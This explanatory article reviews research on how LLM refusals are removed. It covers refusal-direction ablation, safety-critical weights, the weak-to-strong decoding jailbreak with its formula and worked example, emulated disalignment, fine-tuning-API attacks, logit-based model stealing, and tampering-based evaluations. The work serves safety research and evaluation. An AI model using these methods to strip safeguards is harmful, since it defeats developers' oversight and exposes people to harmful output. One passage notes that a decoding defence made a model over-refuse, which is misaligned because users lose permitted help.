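Later studies found that the single-direction account is too simple. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a search for regions of directions that control refusal in Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models. These regions are cones, which means that any mixture of a few basic directions, in positive amounts, also controls refusal. The search found cones of up to five dimensions in every model tested, which is still very few in a space of thousands of dimensions.

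Models also refuse for reasons other than safety, such as when a request is incomplete or asks for something a program can't do. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, calculated directions for 11 kinds of refusal in three models with 7 to 9 billion weights. The cosine similarity between these directions, which is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are at right angles, was typically between 0.4 and 0.6. Yet adding almost any of them had nearly the same effect, making the model refuse more requests of every kind, including harmless ones. The choice of direction mostly changed the wording of the refusals, which ranged from moral objections to terse expressions of confusion.

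Removing directions separated the kinds of refusal more clearly. Joad and colleagues write that removing the main safety direction made safety refusals collapse, while the models still refused roughly 30% to 50% of the incomplete or impossible requests. But across a pool of refused requests of all kinds, removing that direction turned only 1.8% to 14.1% of refusals into answers, depending on the model. Those rates are surprisingly low if safety refusals really collapsed. Removing a direction averaged over all 11 kinds turned 69.5% to 87.1% into answers. The most likely explanation is that refusals share a common core that a varied sample captures better than a narrow one.

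Evidence also suggests that recognising harm and refusing are separate steps. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, reports a 2025 finding by Zhao and colleagues (a different Zhao) that models represent harmfulness at the end of the user's instruction and refusal at the tokens just after it. Some jailbreaks suppressed the refusal while the model still represented the request as harmful. This fits the finding that signs of harm persist deep into an answer.

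Researchers still use the original method on newer models. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026), for example, applies it to Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The direction is useful even if it is only an average of several mechanisms. Attackers can also use it cheaply, since Arditi and colleagues estimate that the computing for a 70-billion-weight model costs less than $5.

### A small share of the weights

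If few features control refusal, perhaps few weights do as well. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, looked for them in Llama-2-7B-Chat and Llama-2-13B-Chat. One of their methods estimates how much the loss $L$ on a set of examples would change if a weight $W_{ij}$ were zero:

$$I(W_{ij}) = \text{average of } \left| W_{ij} \, \frac{\partial L}{\partial W_{ij}} \right|$$

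One study scored how much each weight mattered for refusing harmful requests and for following ordinary instructions, then looked for weights that mattered only for the refusals.

These weights made up about 3% of the total. Without them, the 7-billion-weight model complied with nearly all of 100 harmful instructions, while its average accuracy on six general tests fell from 58% but stayed above 50%. A related method splits each matrix into simpler components called ranks, and about 2.5% of these were critical for safety. Both results depend on a lenient measure, in which any answer without a stock refusal phrase counted as compliance.

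The 3% figure covers only the weights that can be removed without badly damaging the model's general ability. Refusal depends on more than these, because a model has to understand a request for help with fraud in order to refuse it, and that takes much of its general ability. When Wei and colleagues removed the weights with the highest safety scores, including those that also mattered for ordinary instructions, accuracy fell to about 35%.

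If fine-tuning removes refusals by altering the safety-critical weights, freezing those weights should protect the model. Wei and colleagues tested this by freezing increasing shares of the weights, starting with the most safety-critical, and fine-tuning the rest on ordinary instructions. With 100 examples, the attack success rate was 94% with no weights frozen, 94% with almost half frozen, and 89% with two-thirds frozen. Freezing helped noticeably only with ten examples, where freezing two-thirds cut the rate from 53% to 23%.

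The prediction therefore failed. Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning creates new pathways around the original mechanism. The small share of critical weights explains why a narrow edit can delete refusals, but not why fine-tuning removes them so easily.

### Knowledge left from pretraining

If a model already learned harmful information during pretraining, an attack only has to stop the model from refusing to provide it. Attacks that supply no harmful information should then work about as well as those that do.

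A small change is often enough because the model can already answer harmful requests, and the attack only has to remove its refusals. Abliteration, for example, needs harmful requests but no harmful answers. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) used it on an ordinary Llama-3.1-8B as a comparison for models with extra defences. The attack success rate rose from 13% to 85% on one benchmark, and from 5% to 97% and from 7% to 97% on two others. Kuo and colleagues counted a request as answered if any of 96 variants of the attack succeeded, so a single edited model would score lower. They conclude that attackers often fine-tune a model to remove its refusals rather than to give it new abilities. Two other findings support this conclusion. The ten obedience examples in the 2023 fine-tuning study contained nothing harmful, and pretrained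 models answered most harmful instructions before any safety training.

Some of the ability to refuse also seems to come from pretraining. A 2024 study by Kissane and others, cited by Joad and colleagues, found that pretrained models already refuse a substantial number of harmful requests, and that refusal directions from chat models also work in them. Safety training may strengthen a response the model already learned from human text. If that takes little training, it is less surprising that little training can weaken the response.

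Persistent knowledge also explains why attacked models remain capable, since the attack doesn't have to overwrite what they know. But most of the evidence shows only that models comply, not that their answers are correct. Removing refusals should also help an attacker little on topics missing from the pretraining data, unless the attacker supplies the missing material.

### Where the explanations fit together

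Most of these explanations are compatible. Arditi and colleagues calculated the refusal direction from the model's state just after the instruction, when it is about to produce its first word. A model that has lost the direction at that point is also likely to stop opening with "Sorry", and the rest of the answer then follows from the opening. Persistent knowledge explains what the model can do once it complies, but not why it complies, since a model could know how to commit a crime and still refuse very reliably.

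The deliberate fine-tuning attack is the hardest to explain fully. It succeeded against the model with deeper refusals, and also when the safety-critical weights were frozen. If refusals on different topics share a core of features, that could explain why training on some harmful topics removes refusals on others. But removing a refusal direction by hand doesn't prove that fine-tuning removes the same one.

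Some observations fit none of the explanations well. In the 2023 study, accidental fine-tuning weakened refusals on some topics more than on others, but if refusals shared a common opening or direction, we would expect similar losses on every topic. Kuo and colleagues found that an abliterated model with one billion weights still refused several harmful requests, even though its internal states for them had moved towards those for harmless requests. Reasoning models are also difficult to explain by opening words, because their output may begin long before their answer does, and the experiments on opening words used models that answer at once.

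## How can a small model make a large one drop its refusals?

The weak-to-strong jailbreak avoids the cost of fine-tuning a large model: the attacker fine-tunes only a small one, then uses it to steer the large one's choice of words. Zhao and colleagues published the attack in January 2024 and presented it at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2025. (It is unrelated to weak-to-strong generalisation, a research programme on whether strong models can learn well from the judgements of weaker ones.)

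The attack runs three models side by side. The strong model is the large, safety-trained target. The weak safe model is a smaller safety-trained one, usually from the same family. The weak unsafe model is a copy of that small model which no longer refuses, typically because someone has fine-tuned it on harmful examples. At each step, all three calculate probabilities for the next token $y$, given the request and the answer so far, and the attack combines them:

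$$\tilde{P}(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\, P_{\text{strong}}(y) \left( \frac{P_{\text{unsafe}}(y)}{P_{\text{safe}}(y)} \right)^{\alpha}$$

The first factor is the large model's probability for the token. The ratio measures how much more likely the token became when the small model lost its refusals, so it is above 1 for tokens that begin an answer and below 1 for tokens that begin a refusal. The exponent $\alpha$ sets the strength of this correction. At 0 the large model behaves as usual, at 1 the ratio applies unchanged, and higher values amplify it. $Z$ is the sum of the products over the whole vocabulary, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1.

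Suppose the next token can only begin a refusal, begin an answer or do something else, and $\alpha$ is 1:

| Next token | Strong | Weak safe | Weak unsafe | Ratio | Strong × ratio | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.022 | 0.021 | 0.04 |
| Comply | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.96 | 12 | 0.480 | 0.94 |
| Other | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 1 | 0.010 | 0.02 |

The large model began at odds of about 24 to 1 for refusing and ended at about 23 to 1 for complying. With $\alpha$ at 0.5, the two would have been almost even, at 49% for refusing and 48% for complying.

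The correction fades once an answer has begun to comply, because the two small models then give mostly similar probabilities for the next word, and the ratio that multiplies the large model's probabilities moves towards 1. Suppose the safe small model gives three possible next words 60%, 30% and 10%, the unsafe one gives them 65%, 27% and 8%, and the large model gives them 20%, 70% and 10%. The attack changes the large model's figures to 23%, 68% and 9%. The second word is still the most likely by a wide margin, which is why the large model should supply most of the content.

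The attack needs next-token probabilities from all three models. The models must also share a vocabulary, as models from one family usually do, because the rule multiplies their probabilities token by token. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the attack could extend to hosted models that reveal some of their probabilities, but they tested only open-weight ones. *A Comprehensive Security Analysis of Jailbreak Resilience in GPT and DeepSeek Models* (2025) also notes that such attacks depend on exposed probabilities.

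### The ratio as a reward

The same arithmetic had appeared three months earlier, for a different purpose. Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*, wanted to separate what a model gains from pretraining from what it gains from fine-tuning. They treated fine-tuning as a search for the model $\pi$ whose answers earn the highest reward $r$ without straying too far from the original model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

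$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[ r(x,y) \right] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \parallel \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $x$ is the request, $y$ is a whole answer, and $\beta$ is the price of moving away from the original. The best model turns out to be

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{Z(x)}$$

To see why, we can rewrite the quantity to maximise as $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \parallel \pi^*)$. The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$. The divergence in the second is never negative and is zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$, so no other model does better.

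Solving the same equation for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The last term is the same for every answer to a request, so it can't affect which answer scores highest. That leaves the log-ratio of the fine-tuned model's probability for an answer to the original model's, which Mitchell and colleagues call an implicit reward. We can calculate it for any pair of models, even if nobody used a reward in training.

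In the jailbreak, the unsafe small model corresponds to $\pi^*$ and the safe one to $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, so their log-ratio is a reward for dropping refusals. In the table above, with $\beta = 1$, beginning to comply has a reward of 2.5 and beginning to refuse has a reward of −3.8. If we optimize the large safe model for this reward, with a penalty of strength $\beta'$ for moving away from its starting point, the solution is the large model's probability times the small models' probability ratio raised to the power $\beta/\beta'$. This is the attack's rule with $\alpha = \beta/\beta'$. Raising $\alpha$ therefore amounts to letting the large model move further from its safety training for the same reward.

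The derivation applies to whole answers, but the attack works one token at a time. An exact version would need a sum over every possible answer, which is infeasible to compute, so Mitchell and colleagues use an approximation that normalises at each token. The derivation also doesn't establish whether a reward taken from a small model suits a large one, but their experimental results were encouraging. When they applied the effect of fine-tuning a small model to a large pretrained one, the combination closed nearly 70% of the gap in factual accuracy between the small and large fine-tuned models. Helpfulness depended more on the size of the model that was fine-tuned.

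GPT-4 judged both qualities, and it agreed with human annotators only 61% of the time on whether an answer contained a factual error. The researchers checked a sample of the disagreements themselves and agreed with GPT-4 in 77% of them. If the finding carries over to harmful requests, an attacked large model should give more accurate answers than the small unsafe model that steers it.

### Earlier uses of the same arithmetic

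*DExperts* (2021) already contained the formula, written in logits:

$$\tilde{P} = \text{softmax}\left( z + \alpha\,(z^{+} - z^{-}) \right)$$

Softmax turns logits into probabilities. The logits $z$ come from the model to steer, $z^{+}$ from an "expert" trained on desirable text, and $z^{-}$ from an "anti-expert" trained on undesirable text. The method was used, among other things, to make a model's output less toxic. Zhao and colleagues used the unsafe model as the expert and the safe one as the anti-expert.

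Contrastive decoding, which Li and others introduced in 2022, subtracts a scaled version of a small model's log-probabilities from a large model's. This favours whatever the large model has learned and the small one hasn't. Mitchell and colleagues instead apply the difference between two models to a third. *Tuning Language Models by Proxy* (2024), published in the same month as the jailbreak, does the same to adapt large models for people who can't afford to train them. It encourages developers to share their models' output probabilities, which the jailbreak also needs, so that more people can use such methods.

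A month later, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Emulated Disalignment*, showed that an attacker may not have to train anything. Many developers release a pretrained model together with its safety-trained version. The method starts from the pretrained model and pushes it away from the safe one:

$$\tilde{P}(y) \propto P_{\text{base}}(y) \left( \frac{P_{\text{base}}(y)}{P_{\text{aligned}}(y)} \right)^{\alpha}$$

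For the Llama 2 pair with 7 billion weights, classifiers judged 37.0% of the answers harmful. When instructed to be malicious, the pretrained model alone gave harmful answers 21.3% of the time, and the safety-trained model, with similar instructions, 2.1%. Half the requests in each test set were harmless, so we can't compare these averages with the success rates of other attacks. The pretrained model had little safety training to remove, but the experiment shows that a safe version of a model can help make the pretrained version more harmful.

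Zhou and colleagues argue that more effective safety training creates more potential for harm, because an attacker has more to reverse. They tested this on a series of increasingly safe models, and it held for most of the range. For the safest models, the method did much worse than ordinary harmful training and tended to produce brief answers. Raising $\alpha$ also made answers more harmful only up to a point, after which harmfulness fell. Extrapolating from the difference between two models can therefore work for small steps but fail for larger ones.

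### What the jailbreak achieved

Zhao and colleagues attacked five safety-trained models with 13 to 70 billion weights, using helper models with 7 billion. The table shows their results on AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful instructions. They counted an answer as compliant if it contained no stock refusal phrase. GPT-4 also scored a sample of answers for harmfulness, from 1 for a refusal to 5 for full compliance.

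| Target | Complied before | Complied after | GPT-4 score before | GPT-4 score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 1.3% | 99.4% | 1.05 | 3.84 |
| Llama-2-70B-Chat | 0.2% | 99.2% | 1.00 | 4.07 |
| Vicuna-13B | 85.0% | 100.0% | 3.12 | 4.23 |
| Baichuan2-13B | 67.7% | 99.2% | 2.39 | 4.21 |
| InternLM-20B | 92.1% | 100.0% | 3.37 | 4.54 |

The two Llama models provide most of the evidence here, because Vicuna and InternLM already complied with 85% and 92% of the instructions, which left the attack few refusals to remove. Those starting figures also look doubtful. In the shadow alignment study, where people checked the answers by hand, Vicuna-13B answered only 8% of harmful questions before the attack. The two studies used different questions, but the list of stock phrases used to detect refusals probably also missed many of Vicuna's.

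The choice of unsafe helper strongly affects how well the attack works. A heavily compressed helper with 1.3 billion weights still got Llama-2-70B-Chat to comply with 74.0% of the instructions. The rate was only 35.7% when the helper was the ordinary pretrained 7-billion-weight model, with no harmful fine-tuning. One likely reason is that a pretrained model differs from a chat model in much more than its refusals, so the ratio between them also undoes some of the training that taught the chat model to answer questions at all.

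Running two 7-billion-weight helpers beside a 70-billion-weight target adds about 20% to the computation, and two of the compressed helpers add 3.7%. The researchers count no training steps for their attack, but that leaves out fine-tuning the helper. They also justify the method partly by the expense of fine-tuning a model as large as Llama-2-70B-Chat, but Lermen and colleagues had already done that cheaply. The jailbreak therefore matters more as evidence about safety training than as a way for attackers to save money. Even if a developer could prevent people from retraining a model, they could still change how it picks its words.

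### Is the small model necessary?

A much simpler attack worked nearly as well as the weak-to-strong jailbreak on one of the two Llama models. In 2023, Huang and others showed that changing the sampling settings, which control how a program picks tokens from the model's probabilities, was often enough to get past refusals. They tried many settings for each request and kept the most harmful answer. When Zhao and colleagues reran this attack on Llama-2-13B-Chat, it succeeded on 94.0% to 95.9% of AdvBench, depending on which setting they varied, compared with 99.4% for the weak-to-strong jailbreak.

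The harm scores differ more. GPT-4 gave the sampling attack's answers an average of 2.43 to 2.64, compared with 3.84 for the weak-to-strong jailbreak. On the 70-billion-weight model, the sampling attack's success rate fell to between 61.3% and 80.3%, and its average scores were 1.13 to 1.75, so many of the answers counted as successes there can't have given much help. The scores are rough, since a few averages for other attacks in the same comparison fall below 1, which should be impossible on this scale. But the gap between the two attacks is large enough that some inaccuracy wouldn't close it.

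Huang and others had no success changing sampling settings when Meta's system prompt was in place, but the weak-to-strong jailbreak still succeeded on at least 96.5% of requests with a system prompt. Attackers can, however, omit the system prompt.

The unsafe helper complied with 96.5% of AdvBench by itself, so an attacker gains something from the large model only if its answers are better. GPT-4 did score them somewhat higher, at 4.07 on average for the attacked 70-billion-weight model and 3.47 for the helper. The team also found that the two models' answers shared fairly little wording, and concluded that the large model wasn't copying the small one. This is weak evidence, because two models can word the same advice differently, and the answers were fairly similar in meaning (0.79 on a scale where 1 is identical).

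None of the evaluations tested whether the answers would work. Crowd workers rated 100 answers, and their judgments of whether the attack had succeeded matched the phrase list's results every time. Their harm ratings matched the automatic scores much less closely, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.47, although the paper calls these strong. The paper's example of a top-scoring answer, on tax fraud, does little more than describe the offence and remind the reader that the authorities pursue it.

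### A test with right answers

Testing on mathematics avoids this problem, because anyone can check the answers. Lu, Guo and Kong (2026), in *Jailbreaking LLMs via Calibration*, attacked a version of Llama-3.1-70B that other researchers had trained to refuse mathematics problems. They used the ordinary 8-billion-weight model, which answers such problems, as the "unsafe" helper. The table gives the share of competition-style problems that each model answered correctly. The range for the attack covers three strengths of correction.

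| Difficulty | Large model without refusal training | Small helper alone | Large model under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 70% | 61% | 69–72% |
| Level 3 | 52% | 37% | 46–51% |
| Level 5 | 22% | 10% | 11–15% |

At the two easier levels, the attack recovered most or all of the large model's advantage over its helper. This is the best evidence that the jailbreak draws on the large model's knowledge. At the hardest level, most of the advantage disappeared, perhaps partly because some solutions ran past the length limit and counted as failures.

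In this version of the attack, the correction stopped after the opening tokens. When Lu and colleagues applied it throughout the answer, the score on the hardest problems rose to 26%. Getting past the opening is apparently not always enough, at least for long answers. The conditions were also unusually favourable, because the same researchers had trained both models to refuse the same subject. The change in the small model was therefore a good guide to the change in the large one. A developer's real safety training may affect small and large models less evenly.

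### Newer targets

Zhao's team later tried the attack on Llama-3-70B-Instruct, using an 8-billion-parameter model as the helper, and reported a success rate above 95% on 100 malicious questions. When Lu and colleagues tested it on gpt-oss-120b, a more recent open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, the attack's success rate stayed below 30%, even when they extended the correction to every token.

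They explain this with a theory that treats the small models as forecasters. The unsafe small model forecasts what the large model would have written without safety training, and the safe small model forecasts what it writes now. The difference between the forecasts estimates what safety training changed. If both forecasts are right on average, multiplying by their ratio is guaranteed to bring the large model closer to its behaviour before safety training. The improvement is at least the KL divergence between the unsafe and the safe small model, and no other rule can guarantee more. This minimum is 2.3 in the example at the start of this section, and it shrinks to zero as the small models agree more closely.

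Real models don't meet these conditions exactly, as Lu and colleagues acknowledge, and multiplication can magnify errors in small probabilities. If the safe helper gives a word a probability of 0.001% and the unsafe one gives it 0.1%, the rule makes the word a hundred times more likely in the large model, even though both helpers give it a very low probability. Mitchell and colleagues had noticed the same weakness in 2023.

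A modified rule that partly replaces multiplication with addition raised the success rate on gpt-oss-120b to that of the small unsafe model. The original attack's low success rate therefore reflects a limit of the 2024 formula more than an effective safeguard. The only evidence so far is one preprint, whose authors were comparing the old rule with their own.

### Defences against altered decoding

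Zhao and colleagues also proposed a defence called gradient ascent, which runs ordinary training in reverse so that harmful example answers become less likely. They applied 100 such updates to Llama-2-13B-Chat, using 200 harmful questions with answers. The model's other abilities barely changed. With three worked examples in the prompt, for instance, its accuracy on grade-school mathematics fell from 35.03% to 34.95%.

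According to the paper's introduction, this defence reduces the attack success rate by 20%. In the results, it reduced the success rate of the sampling attack by 20% to 40%, but that of the weak-to-strong jailbreak by only 5% to 10%, from about 99%.

The attack is hard to block just by making a harmful opening less likely, and its formula suggests why: it multiplies whatever probability remains by the ratio. Suppose a defence cuts the large model's probability of complying in the first example tenfold, from 4% to 0.4%, and most of the difference goes to refusing. The attack still raises compliance to 60% with $\alpha$ at 1, and to 98% with $\alpha$ at 2.

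In *Strategic Deflection*, Rachidy, Hmamouche and colleagues (2025) tried to make a model's safety depend less on how its response begins. They trained models under attack to answer harmful requests with something that sounds cooperative but is harmless, such as advice on how museums protect their collections when the request is about robbing one. They then tested the models with an attack that forces them to begin with a compliant phrase and suppresses words associated with refusal. The training reduced the attack's success rate from 92.6% to 34.9% on Llama-2-7B-Chat, from 89.3% to 8.5% on Llama-3.2-3B and from 94.7% to 13.1% on Mistral-7B. Qi and colleagues' method, which trains models for deeper refusals, reduced it only to 59.4% on Llama-2-7B-Chat.

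A language model judged these answers. A list of refusal phrases would have counted deflections as successful attacks, because they contain no refusal. The team did not test the weak-to-strong jailbreak. Deflection may work less well against it, since an unsafe helper can make the words of a harmful answer more likely at every token, whereas the attack they tested only forces the opening and suppresses refusals. Anyone with the weights could also fine-tune the deflection away.

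The same arithmetic also lets a small safe model steer a large one towards refusals. *Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding* (2025) reports that the plain version made the large model refuse too much, largely because the two models differed in ability. Its method therefore switches between two ways of combining the models, one for safety and one for usefulness, depending on how closely their predictions match. Like other safeguards around a model, it protects only a hosted service.

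## Why do black-box threat models miss these attacks?

Shadow alignment changes a model's weights, and the weak-to-strong jailbreak changes how each word of its output is selected. In both cases, the attacker can then ask for something harmful in plain language, without a clever prompt. A test that varies only the prompt misses these attacks because it leaves the rest of the system as the developer set it, while anyone who downloads the model can change the weights and the word selection too.

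### Two searches for the worst answer

A prompt test looks for the most harmful answer that any input can produce while the model stays fixed. Let $M$ be the model together with its decoding procedure, $x$ an input, and $h(M, x)$ the harmfulness of the answer on a scale from 0 to 1. The worst case is

$$H_{\text{prompt}} = \max_{x} \, h(M, x)$$

A tampering test also searches over changes to the model. Let $C$ be the set of changes an attacker can make, $U$ a score for ordinary abilities, and $\varepsilon$ the largest share of that score we allow a change to destroy. The worst case is now

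$$H_{\text{tamper}} = \max_{c \in C,\; x} \, h(c(M), x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad U(c(M)) \ge (1-\varepsilon)\, U(M)$$

The limit on lost ability exists because a damaged model can look more dangerous than it is. *Illusory Safety* (Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, 2025), a report from the research organisation FAR.AI, describes an attacked reasoning model that scored over 93% for harmfulness and refused only 1.7% of requests. When the researchers read its output, they found that it had stopped reasoning and its answers were much worse. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) sets the limit at 10% and still reports a worst-case harmfulness score above 0.74 for all 21 models tested.

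Leaving the model alone is one of the changes in $C$, and it costs no ability. The tampering search therefore covers everything that the prompt search covers, and

$$H_{\text{prompt}} \le H_{\text{tamper}}$$

Suppose the worst answer that any prompt can get from the original model scores 0.1. One fine-tuned version scores 0.9 and keeps 98% of the model's abilities, while another scores 0.95 but keeps only half of them. With $\varepsilon$ at 10%, only the first version qualifies, so the tampering result is 0.9. The prompt result of 0.1 is a correct but very loose lower bound on it.

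So a model that fails a prompt test also fails a tampering test. If a model passes the prompt test, $H_{\text{tamper}}$ can still lie anywhere between $H_{\text{prompt}}$ and 1. Llama-2-13B-Chat, for instance, refused every question in Yang and colleagues' test until they fine-tuned it. But passing a prompt test doesn't imply hidden danger, since a model that never learned the harmful material could score low on both measures.

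The result also depends on which changes $C$ contains. Researchers usually define tampering as a change to the weights or internal activations. The weak-to-strong jailbreak changes neither, so a model could resist every change in a set defined this way and still comply with harmful requests when someone alters its decoding.

The inequality compares true worst cases, which no real test finds. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, point out that there are vastly more 20-token strings than particles in the known universe. Testers can therefore only sample. If 10,000 randomly drawn prompts produce no harmful answer, testers can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.03% of such prompts would produce one. This result is of little use for predicting what an attacker will find, because attackers do not draw prompts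 at random. Tampering tests are incomplete too, because they try only a handful of changes out of a practically unlimited number.

Even developers who publish their weights have mostly used prompts to test safety. Che and colleagues note that Meta's reported safety testing of Llama 2 and Llama 3 did not include tampering. In their March 2026 review of open problems, Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported testing the effects of harmful fine-tuning before release.

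### From text to weights

Between sending text and holding the weights there are several intermediate forms of access, and developers offer some of them to paying customers.

| What the attacker can reach | What becomes possible | What still protects |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | Jailbreak prompts, including ones developed on another model | Refusals, filters, monitoring, account checks, withdrawal |
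| Sampling settings | Repeated tries under settings that weaken refusals | The same, but refusals are less reliable |
| Token probabilities | Prompt searches guided by the probabilities; in principle, the weak-to-strong jailbreak | The same, but refusals are less reliable |
| Fine-tuning through the provider | Shadow alignment of a copy that the provider runs | Checks on training data, filters, monitoring, account checks, withdrawal |
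| Internal activations | Removing the refusal direction as the model runs | Whatever the host runs around the model |
| Weights | All of these, out of the developer's sight | Only safeguards in the weights that survive the change |

A customer may have one kind of access without having those in the rows above it. For example, a provider can sell fine-tuning but hide token probabilities.

Even an attacker who can only send text to a model may benefit from having the weights of a different one. Casper and colleagues' 2024 paper on audits describes attacks in which people develop a prompt on an open-weight model, where they can calculate how each change to the wording affects the answer, and then try the prompt on a closed model. Several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 were developed this way.

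Access to sampling settings gives an attacker a little more control. The sampling attack on Llama 2 needed only these settings, but a provider can limit their range or watch for repeated tries. Some interfaces have also let customers add a number to the logits of chosen tokens. This has legitimate uses, such as keeping output to a fixed format, but it could also push an answer towards a compliant opening. That alone is a fairly weak attack. Zhao and colleagues cite earlier work in which forcing Llama 2 to begin with "Sure" succeeded only 33% of the time.

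### Why providers hide token probabilities

An attacker who can see a model's output probabilities can detect progress that doesn't show in the text. If a new wording raises the chance of a compliant first word from 0.1% to 2%, the model will almost certainly still refuse, so an attacker who sees only the text can't tell that the wording helped. With the probabilities, the attacker can see the improvement and build on it.

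Providers had another reason to restrict them, which was to protect the models themselves. A model's last step turns its final internal state $g$ into logits by multiplying it by a matrix $W$:

$$z = W g$$

The vocabulary is much larger than the state, so the logits can't vary independently. Llama models, for example, turned a state of 4,096 numbers or more into 32,000 logits. Suppose a tiny model has a state of two numbers, $a$ and $b$, and calculates three logits as $a$, $b$ and $a + b$. Anyone who sees enough of its logits will notice that the third is always the sum of the other two, and can conclude that the state contains only two numbers. Probabilities reveal nearly as much, because the logarithm of a token's probability is its logit minus the same amount for every token.

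Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, used this relationship on commercial models, with OpenAI's permission for the models they report on. For less than $20, they recovered the whole last layer of two older OpenAI models, up to a mathematical transformation that the outputs can't reveal. They also worked out the size of GPT-3.5 Turbo's internal state but withheld it at OpenAI's request. In the same month, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, published an estimate of that size, about 4,096.

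OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces in response to Carlini and colleagues' attack. The danger was limited, since the researchers saw no obvious way to extract more than the last layer and no immediate practical use for that layer. Hiding the probabilities also removes information that outsiders can use to check whether a provider has quietly updated a model, as Finlayson and colleagues showed.

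These restrictions also hinder the weak-to-strong jailbreak. Even if a hosted model's probabilities were visible, the attacker would still need a way to make the service continue from the token that the combined probabilities selected. Some newer models give customers even less access. According to an error message quoted in a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, reasoning models do not support token probabilities.

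### Fine-tuning someone else's model

A fine-tuning interface lets a customer send training examples to the provider, which trains a private copy of the model and runs it for that customer. The customer never sees the weights but can still change them, so a test of the original model is weak evidence of how the copy will behave.

Qi and colleagues removed GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals in this way in 2023. By February 2025, Murphy and colleagues had done the same to GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro, the strongest models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google then let customers fine-tune. Before the attack, the models refused almost every request on the StrongREJECT test, and none had a harmfulness score above 6%. Afterwards, all scored above 80% and rarely refused. The companies restricted training data in different ways, but none of these restrictions prevented the attack.

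However, the provider still controls everything around the model. Murphy and colleagues write that a simple filter on the model's answers would have stopped their attacks, although they know of no method that guarantees safety against more sophisticated ones. A provider can also test each fine-tuned copy before deploying it, or delete it later. Someone who uses shadow alignment on their own computer faces none of these controls.

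OpenAI is now closing this route. According to its *Deprecations* list, organisations that had not recently used a fine-tuned model have been unable to start new training jobs since 2 July 2026, and the remaining customers will lose that ability on 6 January 2027. Existing fine-tuned models will keep running until OpenAI retires their base models. The software company Tessl wrote in 2026 that business customers could still fine-tune Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude through cloud platforms.

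### Activations, weights and theft

Arditi and colleagues showed that access to a model's activations is enough to remove its refusals without any training. Outsiders seldom get this access to a closed model. Casper and colleagues propose giving auditors "de facto white-box access", which would let them run any analysis on a model through an interface, including fine-tuning, but not copy the weights. They warn that copying is hard to prevent, because an auditor could reconstruct the weights from some internal values. The last-layer attack showed that token probabilities can also reveal some of a model's weights.

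Someone who steals a closed model's weights has the same control over the model as someone who downloads an open-weight one, and the developer may not know about the theft. Unlike a public release, a theft doesn't immediately give everyone access, but everyone can get access if the thief publishes the files. A developer that tests only prompts therefore relies on its computer security as well as its safety training, and prompt tests don't measure how likely a theft is or what the stolen model would do.

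### Tampering as a method of testing

Che and colleagues studied how well models resist tampering and whether tampering tests can also reveal vulnerability to prompt attacks that nobody has invented yet. They compare this approach to structural engineering, where a building must bear several times its expected load. A model that keeps its safeguards when someone alters its weights or activations may be more likely to keep them against a new kind of prompt.

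Their main experiment used 65 versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that had undergone unlearning, training meant to remove particular knowledge, in this case biology that could help with weapons. They produced 64 of the versions by saving eight stages from each of eight unlearning methods, and took the other from earlier work. They then tried to restore the knowledge with five prompt attacks and six forms of tampering, including fine-tuning, removing some of the weights and disturbing the internal activations. They used a multiple-choice test to measure how much came back.

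The original model answered 70% of the questions correctly. The best version from each of the eight unlearning methods scored between 24% and 32%, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four answers. The most successful prompt attack on each version raised the scores only to between 27% and 39%, so someone who tested only prompts might have concluded that most of the knowledge was gone. The most successful form of tampering raised seven of the eight scores to between 57% and 71%. The eighth rose only to 36%, but that version wrote so poorly that its resistance had little practical value.

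Undoing the unlearning took at most 16 weight updates and 128 examples. For six of the eight methods, a single update raised the score by more than 25 percentage points.

On 64 of the 65 versions, the better of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best prompt attack. The UK AI Security Institute then ran an attack that most of the team had no access to, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 versions. In the other cases, the fine-tuning attacks can't have found the worst case, because an attacker who can tamper with the model can also leave it unchanged and use the better prompt.

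Che and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning gives a cautious estimate of what prompts might achieve. That estimate is often much too high to serve as a forecast, so fine-tuning is better suited to suggesting a ceiling. For the unlearning method with the best overall score, the best prompt attack raised accuracy from 26% to 28%, while the best tampering attack raised it to 66%. A developer of a closed model who used the tampering result to forecast prompt attacks would have overestimated accuracy by 38 points, at least for the attacks known at the time.

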